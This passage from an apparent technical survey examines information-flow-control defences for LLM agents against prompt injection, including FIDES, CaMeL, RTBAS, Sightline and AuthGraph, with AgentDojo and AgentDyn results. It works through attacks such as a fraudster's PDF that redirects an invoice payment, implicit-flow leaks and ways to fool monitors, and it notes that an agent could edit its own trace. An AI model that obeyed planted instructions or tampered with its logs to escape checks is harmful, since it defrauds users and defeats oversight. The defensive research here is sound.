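where λ is the loss that the operator will tolerate. When there are more than two labels, the algorithm starts from the join of all the documents' labels and works downwards, abandoning a branch as soon as a label fails. Two labels need only one such comparison. If every document has its own label, the number of model calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

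In the invoice example, suppose the clerk also types the invoice number, so the agent doesn't need the PDF for the reference. The model would then propose the same payment without the PDF, so the call becomes trusted. In the fraud case, only the PDF contains the account number. The model would be very unlikely to produce those digits without the PDF, so the call remains untrusted.

This is a distinction the basic planner couldn't make. But the method gives the whole output one label, so if the reference appears only in the PDF, the entire call stays untrusted, including the account number the clerk typed.

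Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they asked the models which documents had influenced the output.

| Test | Measure | Method, 7B / 70B | Asking the model, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 questions about invented personal records, each with 14 separately labelled documents | Found exactly the right set of labels | 86% / 86% | 2% / 13% |
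| 3,465 questions about pairs of news articles | Improved the label, in the 647 cases where this was possible | 57% / 39% | Not reported |
| 40 conversations with a tool-calling agent | Improved the label, in the 20 cases where this was possible | 17 / 19 | 9 / 16 |

The results on records and news are somewhat idealized, because the researchers scored the correct answer from the dataset instead of the model's own output. The method was also very sensitive to λ, and the best value differed between datasets. An operator would have to tune λ on examples from its own work, such as invoices, which may look very different from the test data.

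The method also lowered some labels by leaving out documents that the answer needed. This happened in 23 percent of the news questions for which the 7B model lowered the label. These mistakes don't break the security guarantee, because the final output comes from the second run, which never receives the excluded documents. The user may get a worse answer, but it can't contain text from those documents. An attacker can still block legitimate work by adding distracting material that keeps the label untrusted.

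### Screening the history in RTBAS

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies selective propagation to the whole agent loop. It divides the history into labelled regions, such as the subject and the body of an email. Before the model writes its next message, a screener selects the regions that the message will depend on, and the join of their labels becomes the label for that step. RTBAS then removes every region whose label is not at or below that join, and the model proposes its tool calls from the remaining regions. The user has to confirm any call that violates the policy.

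For instance, if the screener selects only the clerk's request, the step is labeled trusted and the PDF is hidden from the model. If it selects the PDF, the PDF remains visible and the whole step is labeled untrusted. As in the earlier method, every argument in the step has the same label.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that receives the history with a marker around each region and lists the regions the next step needs. The other uses attention. The agent writes a draft message, and a small open model calculates how strongly the draft depends on each part of the history. The open model stands in for the agent's own model, whose attention weights the vendor doesn't disclose. A small neural network then classifies each region as relevant or irrelevant. It was right on 81 percent of its test examples, which came from 40 AgentDojo cases. AgentDojo was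 also the main benchmark, so the attention screener may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

In the AgentDojo runs, with GPT-4o and the original 629 attack cases, RTBAS skipped forbidden calls instead of asking a user. It stopped every attack that violated the policy. One workspace case was not tracked because a possible injection was in text labeled as the user's own. Under attack, utility fell by less than 1 percent with the judge model and by 3 percent with the attention screener. Without an attack, it fell by 10 percent with the judge model and by 7.4 percent with the attention screener.

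On the Slack tasks, utility without an attack was below average, dropping to 22 percent with the judge and 33 percent with attention. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a web page and act on its contents. Better screening wouldn't help, because the untrusted page determines the action. Likewise, an untrusted document determines the payment whether it is the fraudster's PDF or a genuine invoice.

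Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks about shopping, flights and money transfers to test how RTBAS handles private data. A system that asks the user about every call asked needlessly in 11 of them. The judge model reduced this to 3 and the attention screener to 6. Each of them failed in 4 tasks to ask about a call that needed private data.

For individual tool calls, the judge identified exactly the right categories of private data 70 percent of the time. The attention screener did so 57 percent of the time, about as often as if it had simply assumed that every call reveals every secret in the context. Both screeners roughly doubled the time and cost of the banking tasks. The average task took 4.4 seconds and cost 1.5 US cents without either screener, compared with 9.7 seconds and 3.2 cents with the judge and 8.7 seconds and 2.8 cents with the attention screener.

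A screener's mistake can't put the fraudster's account number into a payment labelled trusted, because the model no longer has the PDF when it writes such a payment. But the screener reads the whole history, including the attacker's text, so that text can still affect whether it keeps or removes the untrusted regions. If the screener removes a genuine warning, the agent may act differently.

### Dropping labels without a second run

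Xu and colleagues keep the original output and remove only the labels, which avoids generating the output a second time. Their tool, Sightline, processes the recorded prompt and output once, which took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call in their tests. It records how strongly each of the model's attention heads (parallel units that compute their own weights) weighted each input when processing the output. A statistical classifier, trained on labelled examples, uses these records to decide whether the output used the input. Xu and colleagues set the classifier's threshold on further examples so that, on average, the tool misses no more than a chosen share of the real flows.

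Sightline was tested with four open models on prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories. With the limit on missed flows set at 1 percent, it missed about 1 percent of real flows and removed 44 to 66 percent of unnecessary labels, depending on the model. RTBAS's attention screener, trained on the same data and held to the same limit, removed 15 to 29 percent. In a test with an agent, Sightline removed about half of the label creep, and no attack call passed the integrity policy.

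In the main test, the outputs did not use 12 to 14 percent of the inputs, so even a perfect tool could have removed only about one label in eight. An agent's long history probably contains more irrelevant material, but many labels would remain because the output depends on the data.

Unlike the methods that rerun the model, this one weakens security when it makes a mistake. If Sightline wrongly decides that the payment didn't use the PDF, the fraudster's account number stays in the call and now has a trusted label. The guaranteed miss rate of at most 1 percent is an average, and it assumes that new prompts resemble those used to set the threshold. A fraudster has good reason to break that assumption by rewriting the PDF until Sightline misjudges it. A 1 percent miss rate may be excellent for an engineer who wants to trace data through an application, but it is a poor guide to how often Sightline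 will miss when somebody is trying to redirect a payment.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with ones that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. A policy would then have to set a limit on how much a stranger may influence a payment. That limit is hard to set for an account number, because changing one digit is enough to misdirect the payment.

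### Explicit secrecy and non-interference

The conservative rule has no statistical error, but what it proves is still limited. Costa and colleagues show that their loop can enforce explicit secrecy. To define it, take the steps of a completed run and write g for their combined effect on the stored data. Two stores d₁ and d₂ are low-equivalent, written d₁ =ₗ d₂, if they agree on every public value. Their secret values may differ. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if, for the store d₁ on which it took place and every low-equivalent store d₂,

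g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

This means replaying the same steps with different secrets produces the same public values. A step that copies a secret field to a public web page fails this test, because the page would change with the secret.

Non-interference is stronger because it allows the agent to choose its steps afresh. If A(d) is the store after the agent has run on d, non-interference requires that

A(d₁) =ₗ A(d₂) whenever d₁ =ₗ d₂

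An example shows the difference between them. Suppose the agent has a tool, `pause_payments()`, that takes no arguments and displays a notice to all suppliers on the company's supplier portal. The clerk asks the agent to check the company's confidential cash balance and call the tool if it is below 50,000 euros. The balance is 30,000 euros, so the agent calls the tool.

| Cash balance | The same steps replayed | The agent runs afresh |
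|---|---|---|
| 30,000 euros | Notice appears | Notice appears |
| 80,000 euros | Notice appears | No notice |

The replayed steps produce the notice whatever the balance is, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. But it violates non-interference, because when the agent decides afresh, its decision depends on the balance. A supplier who knows the clerk's rule can tell from the portal which side of 50,000 the balance is on. No argument contained the balance, and there was no argument to label. Security researchers call this kind of leak an implicit flow.

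A single yes-or-no choice based on a secret reveals only one bit. But if an agent chose which of ten public pages to open based on one digit of an account number, anyone who could see its requests would learn that digit, and a series of such choices could reveal the whole number.

A policy could also block the call by checking the label on the tool name, which is secret once the agent has read the balance. To get non-interference this way, the policy would have to block essentially every publicly visible change after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues reject as too restrictive. They claim only explicit secrecy for FIDES, not non-interference. Their analysis also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out side channels such as timing and network packet size.

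The formal definition from Costa and colleagues doesn't cover every leak, because it counts the model's messages, and hence the arguments of its calls, as part of the fixed steps. If the model reads a secret and retypes it in a public post, a replay produces the same post, so the definition alone doesn't rule out the leak. The label check does catch it, because the retyped text inherits the context label and the confidentiality policy checks that label against the post's readers.

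*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a small formal language for agent programs, is designed for non-interference. It keeps a label for the program's current position, which includes the labels of the data that led the program there. A program that has branched on a secret can't send a message to a public conversation from inside that branch, even if the message contains nothing secret. Checking a label can also leak information, so the result of the check gets its own label. This closes the gap in the portal example, but it has the drawback that Costa and colleagues were unwilling to accept.

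*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) measured missed flows and false alarms in scenarios where the flows were known. FIDES detected 17 of 40 implicit flows through the agent's choice of actions, and it reported a flow in 94 of 140 scenarios that had none. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) points out that a policy's denials can also carry information, because the agent observes them and may act on what it infers.

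Implicit flows affect integrity too. A forged notice in the PDF could lead the agent to conclude that Norden Paper has withdrawn its invoice. The agent would then never propose the payment, so the policy decision point would have no call to check and the supplier would go unpaid.

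## Keeping untrusted values out of the planning model

Label creep begins once the planning model, which chooses each tool call, has read the fraudster's PDF. An alternative is to keep the PDF's text out of that model's context. The program around the model stores the text and gives the model a hidden variable, a name it can pass to tools without reading the value it stands for.

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to email the finance manager a summary of Norden Paper's invoice. The request settles which tool to use and who gets the email. Only the summary has to come from the PDF, so the parts of the call can have different labels:

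| Part of the call | Where it came from | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of `send_email` | The clerk's request | Trusted |
| Recipient | The clerk's request | Trusted |
| Body | The PDF, summarized by a second model | Untrusted |

A policy can require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted body, because sending a misleading summary usually does less harm than sending company data to a stranger. The basic planner can't support such a policy because it gives every part of the call the same label.

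### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs both models and stores the values that pass between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the pattern works as follows:

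1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model writes a reply that contains `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary when it displays the reply.

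If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the model that can delete mail never receives that instruction. The quarantined model may try to obey it, but has no tool for deleting mail. Willison allows the quarantined model's output to pass directly to the privileged model only if software can verify it, as with a choice from a fixed list of categories.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker can also trick the user, for example with a manipulated summary that persuades them to copy private data into a malicious website.

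Suppose the clerk types no account number, so the privileged model asks the quarantined model to find it in the PDF. The controller stores the fraudster's number as `$VAR2`, and the privileged model calls `send_payment` with that variable. Every step follows the pattern, but the money still goes to the fraudster. Hiding the PDF from the privileged model protects the agent's choice of action, but stopping this payment also requires a label on `$VAR2` and a policy that checks it.

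### f-secure and Prompt Flow Integrity

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) adds integrity labels to this division. In its design, f-secure, a planner writes one step at a time in a fixed format that names the tool and its inputs. An executor carries out the step, and a security monitor stores the result and gives the planner a reference to it, such as `{Data_output:1}`. The planner can load the result itself only if it is labeled trusted. The monitor checks each item separately, so if a search returns two emails from colleagues and one from a stranger, the planner can still read the colleagues' emails.

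Wu and colleagues prove that untrusted data can't influence the planned steps. Take two collections of data, Q₁ and Q₂, that agree on everything trusted but may differ in everything else. For any user request q and any sequence of steps π,

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

An attacker who rewrites the PDF therefore can't make any sequence of steps more or less likely. But the guarantee doesn't cover the untrusted values, because the steps only refer to them. For example, a payment to the account in `{Data_output:2}` is the same step whichever account number the PDF contains.

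According to Costa and colleagues, f-secure's implementation also falls short of what was proved, because implicit flows can still affect its plans. The rule for failed steps may allow this. When a step fails, the monitor requests another from the planner, so a document that makes a tool fail could change what the agent does next.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system with a trusted agent and an untrusted agent that has fewer privileges. The system replaces untrusted data with identifiers before the trusted agent receives it. It also checks for untrusted data flowing into privileged tools. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the system asks the user to authorize such uses, which would give the clerk a chance to notice the fraudster's account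 number.

The checks also address attacks that need no planted command. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds a fake guide and runs its commands, which install malware. By asking the agent to follow the guide, the user had already told it to treat a stranger's text as instructions.

Across several models, an ordinary agent securely completed 27.84 percent of AgentDojo tasks. With Prompt Flow Integrity, that share rose to 55.67 percent and no attack succeeded.

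### CaMeL's program

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, goes further and fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes its main parts. The planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted content and must return them in a prescribed format. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and who may read it. Each tool has a policy function that checks these labels before the tool runs. CaMeL is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", and in this design "capabilities" means the labels on data.

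For the honest payment, in which the clerk typed the account number, the program might look like this:

```
mail = search_mailbox("invoice from Norden Paper")
pdf  = open_attachment(mail)
ref  = quarantined_model("Find the invoice number", pdf)
send_payment("Norden Paper", typed_account, 8200, ref)
```

At the last line, the clerk is the only source of the payee, account number and amount. The reference comes from both the clerk and the PDF's author. A policy that treats the account number as a protected argument, meaning that it restricts which sources the number may come from, can allow this call. If the clerk had not typed the number, the program would have to extract it from the PDF, and the same policy would block the payment.

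The list of permitted readers matters when data leaves the company. If the program emailed the invoice, the policy for `send_email` could check whether the recipient is on that list.

Moving the work into a program also makes labels more precise, because the interpreter has to make a conservative assumption only where the quarantined model combines several inputs.

The main restriction is that the planning model can't revise the program after a tool returns something unexpected. Kolluri and colleagues describe this as a plan that can't depend on tool results. The program can still contain a loop or an error that depends on data, so implicit flows remain possible. Tallam and Miller describe a program that requests a web page as many times as a secret number specifies. For such loops, they recommend a strict mode that would either block tool calls that change anything or require the user to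 confirm them.

CaMeL also treats the user's first message as trusted. If the clerk pastes the fraudster's email into the request, CaMeL treats the account number in it as the clerk's own. Tallam and Miller suggest labeling the contents of uploaded files separately, which would help if the clerk uploaded the PDF but not if the clerk retyped the number from it.

If each model request takes one to two seconds, a job that sends ten emails to the quarantined model one at a time could take more than ten seconds. A company with hundreds of tools would also need hundreds of policy functions, which different teams might write inconsistently.

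### HIDE and EXPAND in FIDES

FIDES, by contrast, chooses one call at a time and can adjust its plan along the way. It hides a value only if showing it would make the context label more restrictive. When a tool result arrives, a procedure that Costa and colleagues call HIDE does the following:

1. It compares the result's label with the context label. If the result's label is not at or below the context label, HIDE stores the value and its label in a new variable and gives the planning model the variable's name.
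2. Otherwise, if the result is a list or a record with several fields, HIDE repeats the comparison for each part.
3. It shows the planning model any remaining values.

The context label stays the same because every value that would have raised it is now hidden in a variable. The planning model can still read the trusted parts of a result, which it couldn't do if the agent hid everything.

EXPAND works in the other direction. When the planning model proposes a call, EXPAND replaces each variable name in the arguments with the stored value and its label. Any argument that the model wrote itself gets the label of the model's own output. The policy check comes next. In Costa and colleagues' notation, where f is the tool, the a's are arguments and superscripts are labels, the resulting call has a separate label for each argument:

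f^ℓ [a₁^ℓ₁, a₂^ℓ₂, …, aₙ^ℓₙ]

With FIDES, the honest payment to Norden Paper goes like this. The labels shown are for integrity only.

| Step | What the planning model receives | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk makes the request | The full request, with the account number | Trusted |
| Look up Norden Paper | The company's record | Trusted |
| Search the mailbox | Time of arrival, and names for the subject and attachment | Trusted |
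| Open the PDF | A name for its text | Trusted |
| Ask the quarantined model for the invoice number | A name for the answer | Trusted |
| Call `send_payment` | The tool's confirmation, if the policy allows the call | Trusted |

The payee, amount and account number in the final call are trusted, and only the reference is untrusted. With the basic planner, all four were untrusted, so the policy blocked the payment. If the account number had come from the PDF, it would also be untrusted, so a policy that checks its label could allow the honest payment and block the fraudulent one.

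The planning model can use a variable's contents in two ways. It can send a question about the variable to the quarantined model through the `query_llm` tool. The answer goes into another variable, labelled with the join of the context label and the labels of the variables used. The planning model can also call `inspect`, which shows it the value and raises the context label to reflect the variable's label. After an `inspect` call, the same restrictions apply to FIDES as to the basic planner.

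Hiding a text from the planning model doesn't make the quarantined model's answer reliable. An email being summarized might instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and it might comply. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of outside emails.

### Fixed actions and actions that depend on the data

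Whether an agent can avoid reading untrusted text depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the tools return. Let D be all the possible states of the mailbox, files and other stored data, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task in state d. The task is data-independent if

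⋂ S(d) over all d in D ≠ ∅

which means at least one sequence works in every state. Otherwise, the task is data-dependent. In their examples, passing on a hidden variable counts as the same action whatever the variable contains.

For a data-independent task, they take a request to summarize the top three emails and send the summary to a named Slack user. FIDES can complete it with three calls:

1. `read_emails(number=3)` puts the emails in `#read_emails_0`.
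2. `query_llm(prompt="Summarize ...", input=#read_emails_0)` puts the summary in `#query_llm_0`.
3. `send_message(to=user, message=#query_llm_0)` sends it.

The agent could have listed these calls before it opened the mailbox. The choice of tool and the recipient are trusted, and the message is untrusted.

Their data-dependent example is a request to check the same three emails for a meeting invitation and create a calendar event if there is one. The agent should call `set_event` if an email proposes Friday at 3 pm with Alice and Charlie, and stop if no email proposes a meeting. No single sequence of tool calls is right in both cases, so the planning model has to learn something about the emails.

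If the planning model inspects untrusted values in full, its context becomes untrusted, and a policy that requires a trusted choice of action blocks `set_event`. Costa and colleagues work around this by having the quarantined model answer only yes or no and letting the policy accept that much untrusted information. The planning model inspects the answer, then passes the date and participants to `set_event` in a hidden variable.

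Data-independent tasks aren't necessarily safe. The plan for "Pay the bill in this file" is always the same two calls, one to read the file and one to send the money, but the file determines who gets paid.

### FIDES's results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with all its features except the one that limits the quarantined model's answers to restricted types, such as yes or no. They compared it with the basic planner and with a variable-passing planner that hides untrusted values but can't inspect them or query the quarantined model. They also included AgentDojo's tool filter, which uses a model at the start to select the tools the task needs and removes the others.

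GPT-4o served as both the planning and the quarantined model, and the researchers repeated the utility tests with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. They averaged the results over five runs. In the attacks, the planted text told the agent which of its tools to call. With GPT-4o, the numbers of successful injections were:

| Agent | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 152 | 0 |
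| Tool filter | 20 | Not tested |
| Variable-passing planner | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Hiding untrusted text prevented most attacks even without a policy. The 21 that succeeded against FIDES did so because the planning model could inspect untrusted variables and then continue as before, which the policy checks prevented.

These counts leave out cases that AgentDojo scored as successes but Costa and colleagues did not. With checks on, AgentDojo reported 20 successes against the basic planner and 3 against FIDES. In some of these cases, the agent requested a forbidden call but the policy blocked it. In others, the policy allowed the action because it leaked nothing, as when the agent added a calendar event with no participants.

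Excluding those is reasonable, but a third group deserves more caution. In these cases, the attacker only changed text the user would read, for example by inserting praise for a particular hotel. FIDES doesn't try to prevent this, although a clerk might well act on a manipulated summary.

The policy for sending money has a more serious gap because it checked the label of the tool call but not the labels of its arguments. An agent that had the quarantined model extract an account number from the PDF could therefore pay the fraudster without violating the policy. The zero in the table shows that attackers couldn't make the agent start a forbidden action, but they might still have been able to redirect a payment the user had requested. FIDES can check argument labels too, but requiring a trusted payee would block the task of paying a bill from a file.

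The next table gives utility without attacks, as the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o / o1.

| Setting | Basic, no checks | Basic, with checks | Variable passing, with checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 / 70.0 | 37.0 / 48.0 | 48.0 / 26.0 | 63.5 / 77.5 | 59.0 / 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 / 82.0 | 73.0 / 75.0 | 44.0 / 4.0 | 50.0 / 75.0 | 41.0 / 68.0 |
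| Banking | 98.8 / 96.2 | 37.5 / 37.5 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 65.0 / 78.8 | 52.5 / 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 / 87.6 | 20.0 / 17.1 | 35.2 / 17.1 | 63.8 / 79.0 | 47.6 / 54.3 |

With checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner in three of the four settings. Averaged over all four, its lead was 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. Costa and colleagues describe the loss compared with an unprotected agent as modest, which seems to understate it. With checks on, FIDES's average completion rate was 34 points lower than the unprotected basic planner's with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1.

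Travel is the exception because many of its tasks use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks. The checks therefore barely affected the basic planner. FIDES still had to use hidden variables, which GPT-4o often handled badly. It sometimes confused their names or failed to query the quarantined model when needed. With o1, the gap in travel shrank from 32 points to 7.

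The variable-passing planner's scores with GPT-4o look better than they should, because the agent sometimes guessed correctly and also got credit for tasks in which the right response was to do nothing. In one banking task, it had to find the price of a New Year's gift but couldn't read the transaction descriptions, so it picked the only transaction dated 1 January.

The overall results were similar under attack. With GPT-4o and policy checks, FIDES completed 64.0 percent of workspace tasks and the basic planner completed 43.4 percent. The respective figures were 37.9 and 66.4 percent in travel, 56.9 and 37.5 percent in banking, and 41.9 and 9.5 percent in Slack.

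Costa and colleagues also sorted the tasks by hand, which makes it possible to estimate how much a better model could help. Under their policies, a perfect model should complete every data-independent task. These make up 95 percent of workspace tasks and 90 percent of travel tasks, so FIDES with o1 had plenty of room to improve there. In banking and Slack, they make up only 56 and 57 percent, and FIDES with o1 had already reached 56.2 and 54.3 percent. Many of the remaining banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

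Kolluri and colleagues, who later built a planner called Prudentia on top of FIDES, repeated the comparison with newer OpenAI models. With o3-mini and no human approvals, FIDES completed 50.1 percent of AgentDojo tasks, and the basic planner with label checks completed 35.5 percent. They also counted how many calls a person would have to approve in the tasks the agent completed. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark. The basic planner with label checks needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8, with similar completion rates.

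Current models are well ahead of GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini and would probably make fewer mistakes with variables. They would still face the same limit in banking and Slack unless the policy or the way they read data changed.

### AgentDyn's test of early plans

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo makes designs that fix the plan early look better than they are. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to replan. Costa and colleagues' classification implies about 20 data-dependent tasks, but on either count most tasks suit a fixed plan.

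AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases across shopping, GitHub and daily life. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.49 in AgentDojo. In every task, the agent encounters at least one helpful instruction from a third party and has to adapt its plan. For example, when a payment exceeds $500, the bank replies that it has emailed a one-time code to verify the account. If this happened during the payment to Norden Paper, the agent would have to return to the mailbox, find the code and enter it. A program written from the clerk's request alone would probably lack those steps.

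Li and colleagues tested ten defences, and the table shows those that restrict the agent's plan or tools. Progent updates the agent's tool permissions during the run. DRIFT makes an initial plan, and its validator can approve departures from that plan.

| Defence | Utility without attack, GPT-4o | Utility without attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attack success, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 71.7% | 37.8% |
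| Tool filter | 8.3% | 0% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 28.3% | 0.8% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the twelve models tested, including GPT-5.1. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed program. The tool filter failed for a similar reason, as it often removed tools that seemed irrelevant at the start but were needed later. DRIFT's validator let it complete more tasks, though it completed only 1.7 percent with GPT-5.1.

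Some of CaMeL's failures could come from policies that didn't fit the new tools, as well as from vague requests. *AutoDojo* (2026), another study of prompt-injection defences, leaves CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each setting. It also classes 18 of the 60 requests as fully specified, so vague requests alone don't easily explain a score of exactly zero on every model.

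The test conditions also put cautious agents at a disadvantage. Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking. That ruled out asking for confirmation, one of the three results a policy decision point can return. In a company, the clerk might have approved the extra step, and the task would have gone ahead.

A company might want to block some of the instructions that AgentDyn treats as helpful. In one shopping scenario, a friend emails to ask for a replacement light bulb and supplies the username and password of the account to charge. An attacker could send much the same email. If a label policy stops the purchase until the user confirms it, the policy is working as intended, even though AgentDyn counts the task as a failure.

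Li and colleagues see more promise in training models to resist injections. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained for this purpose, completed 55 percent of the tasks, and 9 percent of attacks against it succeeded. That attack success rate may be acceptable for an assistant that drafts replies, but it is far too high for one that pays invoices, especially since Li and colleagues describe their attacks as relatively weak against the latest models.

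They didn't test FIDES, which could in principle respond to the bank's message because it doesn't commit to a program in advance. But if it read the full email to find out what the bank wanted, its context would become untrusted. A policy that requires a trusted choice of action would then block the payment unless someone approved it.

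## Recovering an argument's source from the record of a run

FIDES and CaMeL control what the planning model reads, so a company can use them only if it can rebuild the agent. Many companies buy a finished agent or run one on a framework they can't easily change. They can usually still record a trace of the run, which contains the user's request, every tool call with its arguments, and every result. Before each consequential action, a monitor can read the trace, infer where each argument came from, and pass that source to the policy decision point as a label.

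An inferred source is weaker evidence than a label the program carried with the value. The planning model's input included everything, even the fraudster's PDF, and the trace doesn't show which parts the model used. Conservative propagation avoids the problem by tainting every argument, but a monitor meant to allow the honest payment has to infer the source of each one.

The monitor also depends on the trace being genuine, because an agent that could edit its own log could hide the source of a payment. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* by Wang and colleagues covers 71 works and finds that few report any protection against tampering with traces.

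### Searching earlier results for a value

The simplest method is a text search. When the agent proposes a payment, the monitor searches for the account number in the clerk's request, then in the results of trusted tools, then in everything else. It finds the number in the request in the honest case, but only in the PDF in the fraud case. The search uses no language model, so no instructions the fraudster writes can change the result.

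The method suits account numbers because an attacker needs the agent to copy them exactly. *ActGuard* (2026), a system that audits calls before they run, also relies on the observation that manipulated arguments often appear word for word, or nearly so, in earlier tool results.

The agent changes other arguments before passing them to a tool. It may add up two invoices, turn "next Friday" into a date or summarize an email, and then the search finds nothing. A naive search can also miss an account number if the PDF prints it in groups of four digits and the agent removes the spaces. The monitor can fix this by removing spaces from both the PDF text and the argument, but it has no similar fix for a sum or a summary.

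Common values cause the opposite error. The amount 8,200 appears in both the clerk's request and the PDF, so a match doesn't show which one the agent used. A short reference such as "12" may appear in dozens of places by chance.

A match also shows only that a text contains a value, not that the text's author approved using it. Suppose the clerk writes "don't pay into their old account" and includes the old number. If a planted instruction then makes the agent use that account, the search finds the number in the clerk's request and treats it as trusted.

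### AuthGraph's expected sources

AuthGraph, the defence by Wang and colleagues, narrows the search to the tool that should have supplied the argument. It works in six steps:

1. A planner, which is a separate language model, receives only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down the tool calls it expects.
2. For each security-critical argument of a tool that changes something, the planner also states an allowed source. This can be the user's request, an exact value from the results of named tools, a value derived from those results, or any source at all.
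3. The agent runs as usual, and another model turns the trace into a graph of how information moved.
4. A checker compares the planned calls with the actual ones in order. If the plan is finished and the agent calls a tool that the plan never authorized, ordinary code blocks the call.
5. If an unauthorized tool appears earlier in the run, a model decides whether the call is a harmless extra step or a suspicious one.
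6. If the tool is authorized, the checker examines the arguments. For an exact value, it searches the raw results of the named tools. If it finds nothing, a model decides.

The planner reads no tool results in the first two steps, so an attacker's text can't influence the plan. The model that builds the graph does read that text and may record false sources. Wang and colleagues expect this, so the checker ignores the sources recorded in the graph and uses only the sequence of tool calls, which the trace already contains. The protection therefore comes mainly from comparing a clean plan with the raw trace.

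In their example, a user asks the agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to the calendar. An attacker has edited a hotel listing to recommend flight code EVIL-123 and instruct the agent to verify the booking on a web page. The planner has specified that the flight code must come from `search_flights`.

| Flight code | In the `search_flights` results | In the `search_hotels` results |
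|---|---|---|
| FL-456 | Yes | No |
| FL-789 | Yes | No |
| EVIL-123 | No | Yes |

The agent first tries to open the attacker's page. The plan has no such step, and the checker's model classifies the call as suspicious and blocks it. The agent then calls `book_flight` with EVIL-123. The plan does include this tool, and the code appears elsewhere in the trace. But the checker looks only in the flight results, which contain just the two genuine codes, and Wang and colleagues report that it detects the attack. A simple trusted/untrusted label couldn't distinguish EVIL-123 from the genuine codes if both searches return outside data.

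The instructions that Wang and colleagues publish for the checker's model cast doubt on this result. After a failed search, the model receives the results of the named tools and must accept the value unless it can quote an injected sentence from those results that calls for it. It also must not treat an untraceable value as evidence of an attack. Here, the planted sentence is in the hotel results, which the model doesn't receive, so it would accept EVIL-123 if it followed its instructions literally. An operator could close this gap by denying the call, or asking a human, whenever the search for an exact value fails.

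The planner also has to guess which source has authority. If the clerk types no account number, the planner might name the supplier lookup, and the fraudster's number would fail the search. But it might equally name the tool that opens attachments, since invoices usually contain bank details, and the fraudster's number would pass. The planner reads the tool descriptions, but these may not include the company's rule about who can change a supplier's account. The checker skips any argument for which the planner states no source.

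When a task needs a new plan after the agent has read something, the planner receives the actual tool result and writes the remaining steps. Code restricts these steps to tools in the original plan, but an attacker's text can now influence which sources the planner allows.

Wang and colleagues exclude attacks in which the user told the agent to rely on the corrupted source. In one of their cases, the user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository and says that her details are in a certain folder. An attacker has planted an instruction in her file to invite a different address. Let π(t) be the tool names and kinds of source in run t. The legitimate run and the attacked run then look identical:

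π(t_legitimate) = π(t_attacked)

Any check that uses only this information must give both runs the same verdict. Wang and colleagues argue that the user chose to trust the file, so the agent stayed within its authority. A company that had paid a fraudster would probably still count this as a failure. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of tasks in their AgentDyn evaluation delegate trust in this way. Two of 60 samples were missed attacks of this kind, and the researchers left both out of the reported results.

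### AuthGraph's results and the comparison with CaMeL

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo's original 629 attack cases, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40 to 1 percent, while utility without an attack fell from 79 to 76 percent. The table gives Wang and colleagues' figures for AuthGraph and the systems compared with it. SecAlign uses its own model instead of GPT-4o. The time and token figures come from a separate cost measurement on AgentDojo.

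| Defence | Attack success | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 54% | 5.3 s | 11,200 |
| SecAlign | 2% | 76% | 74% | Not reported | Not reported |
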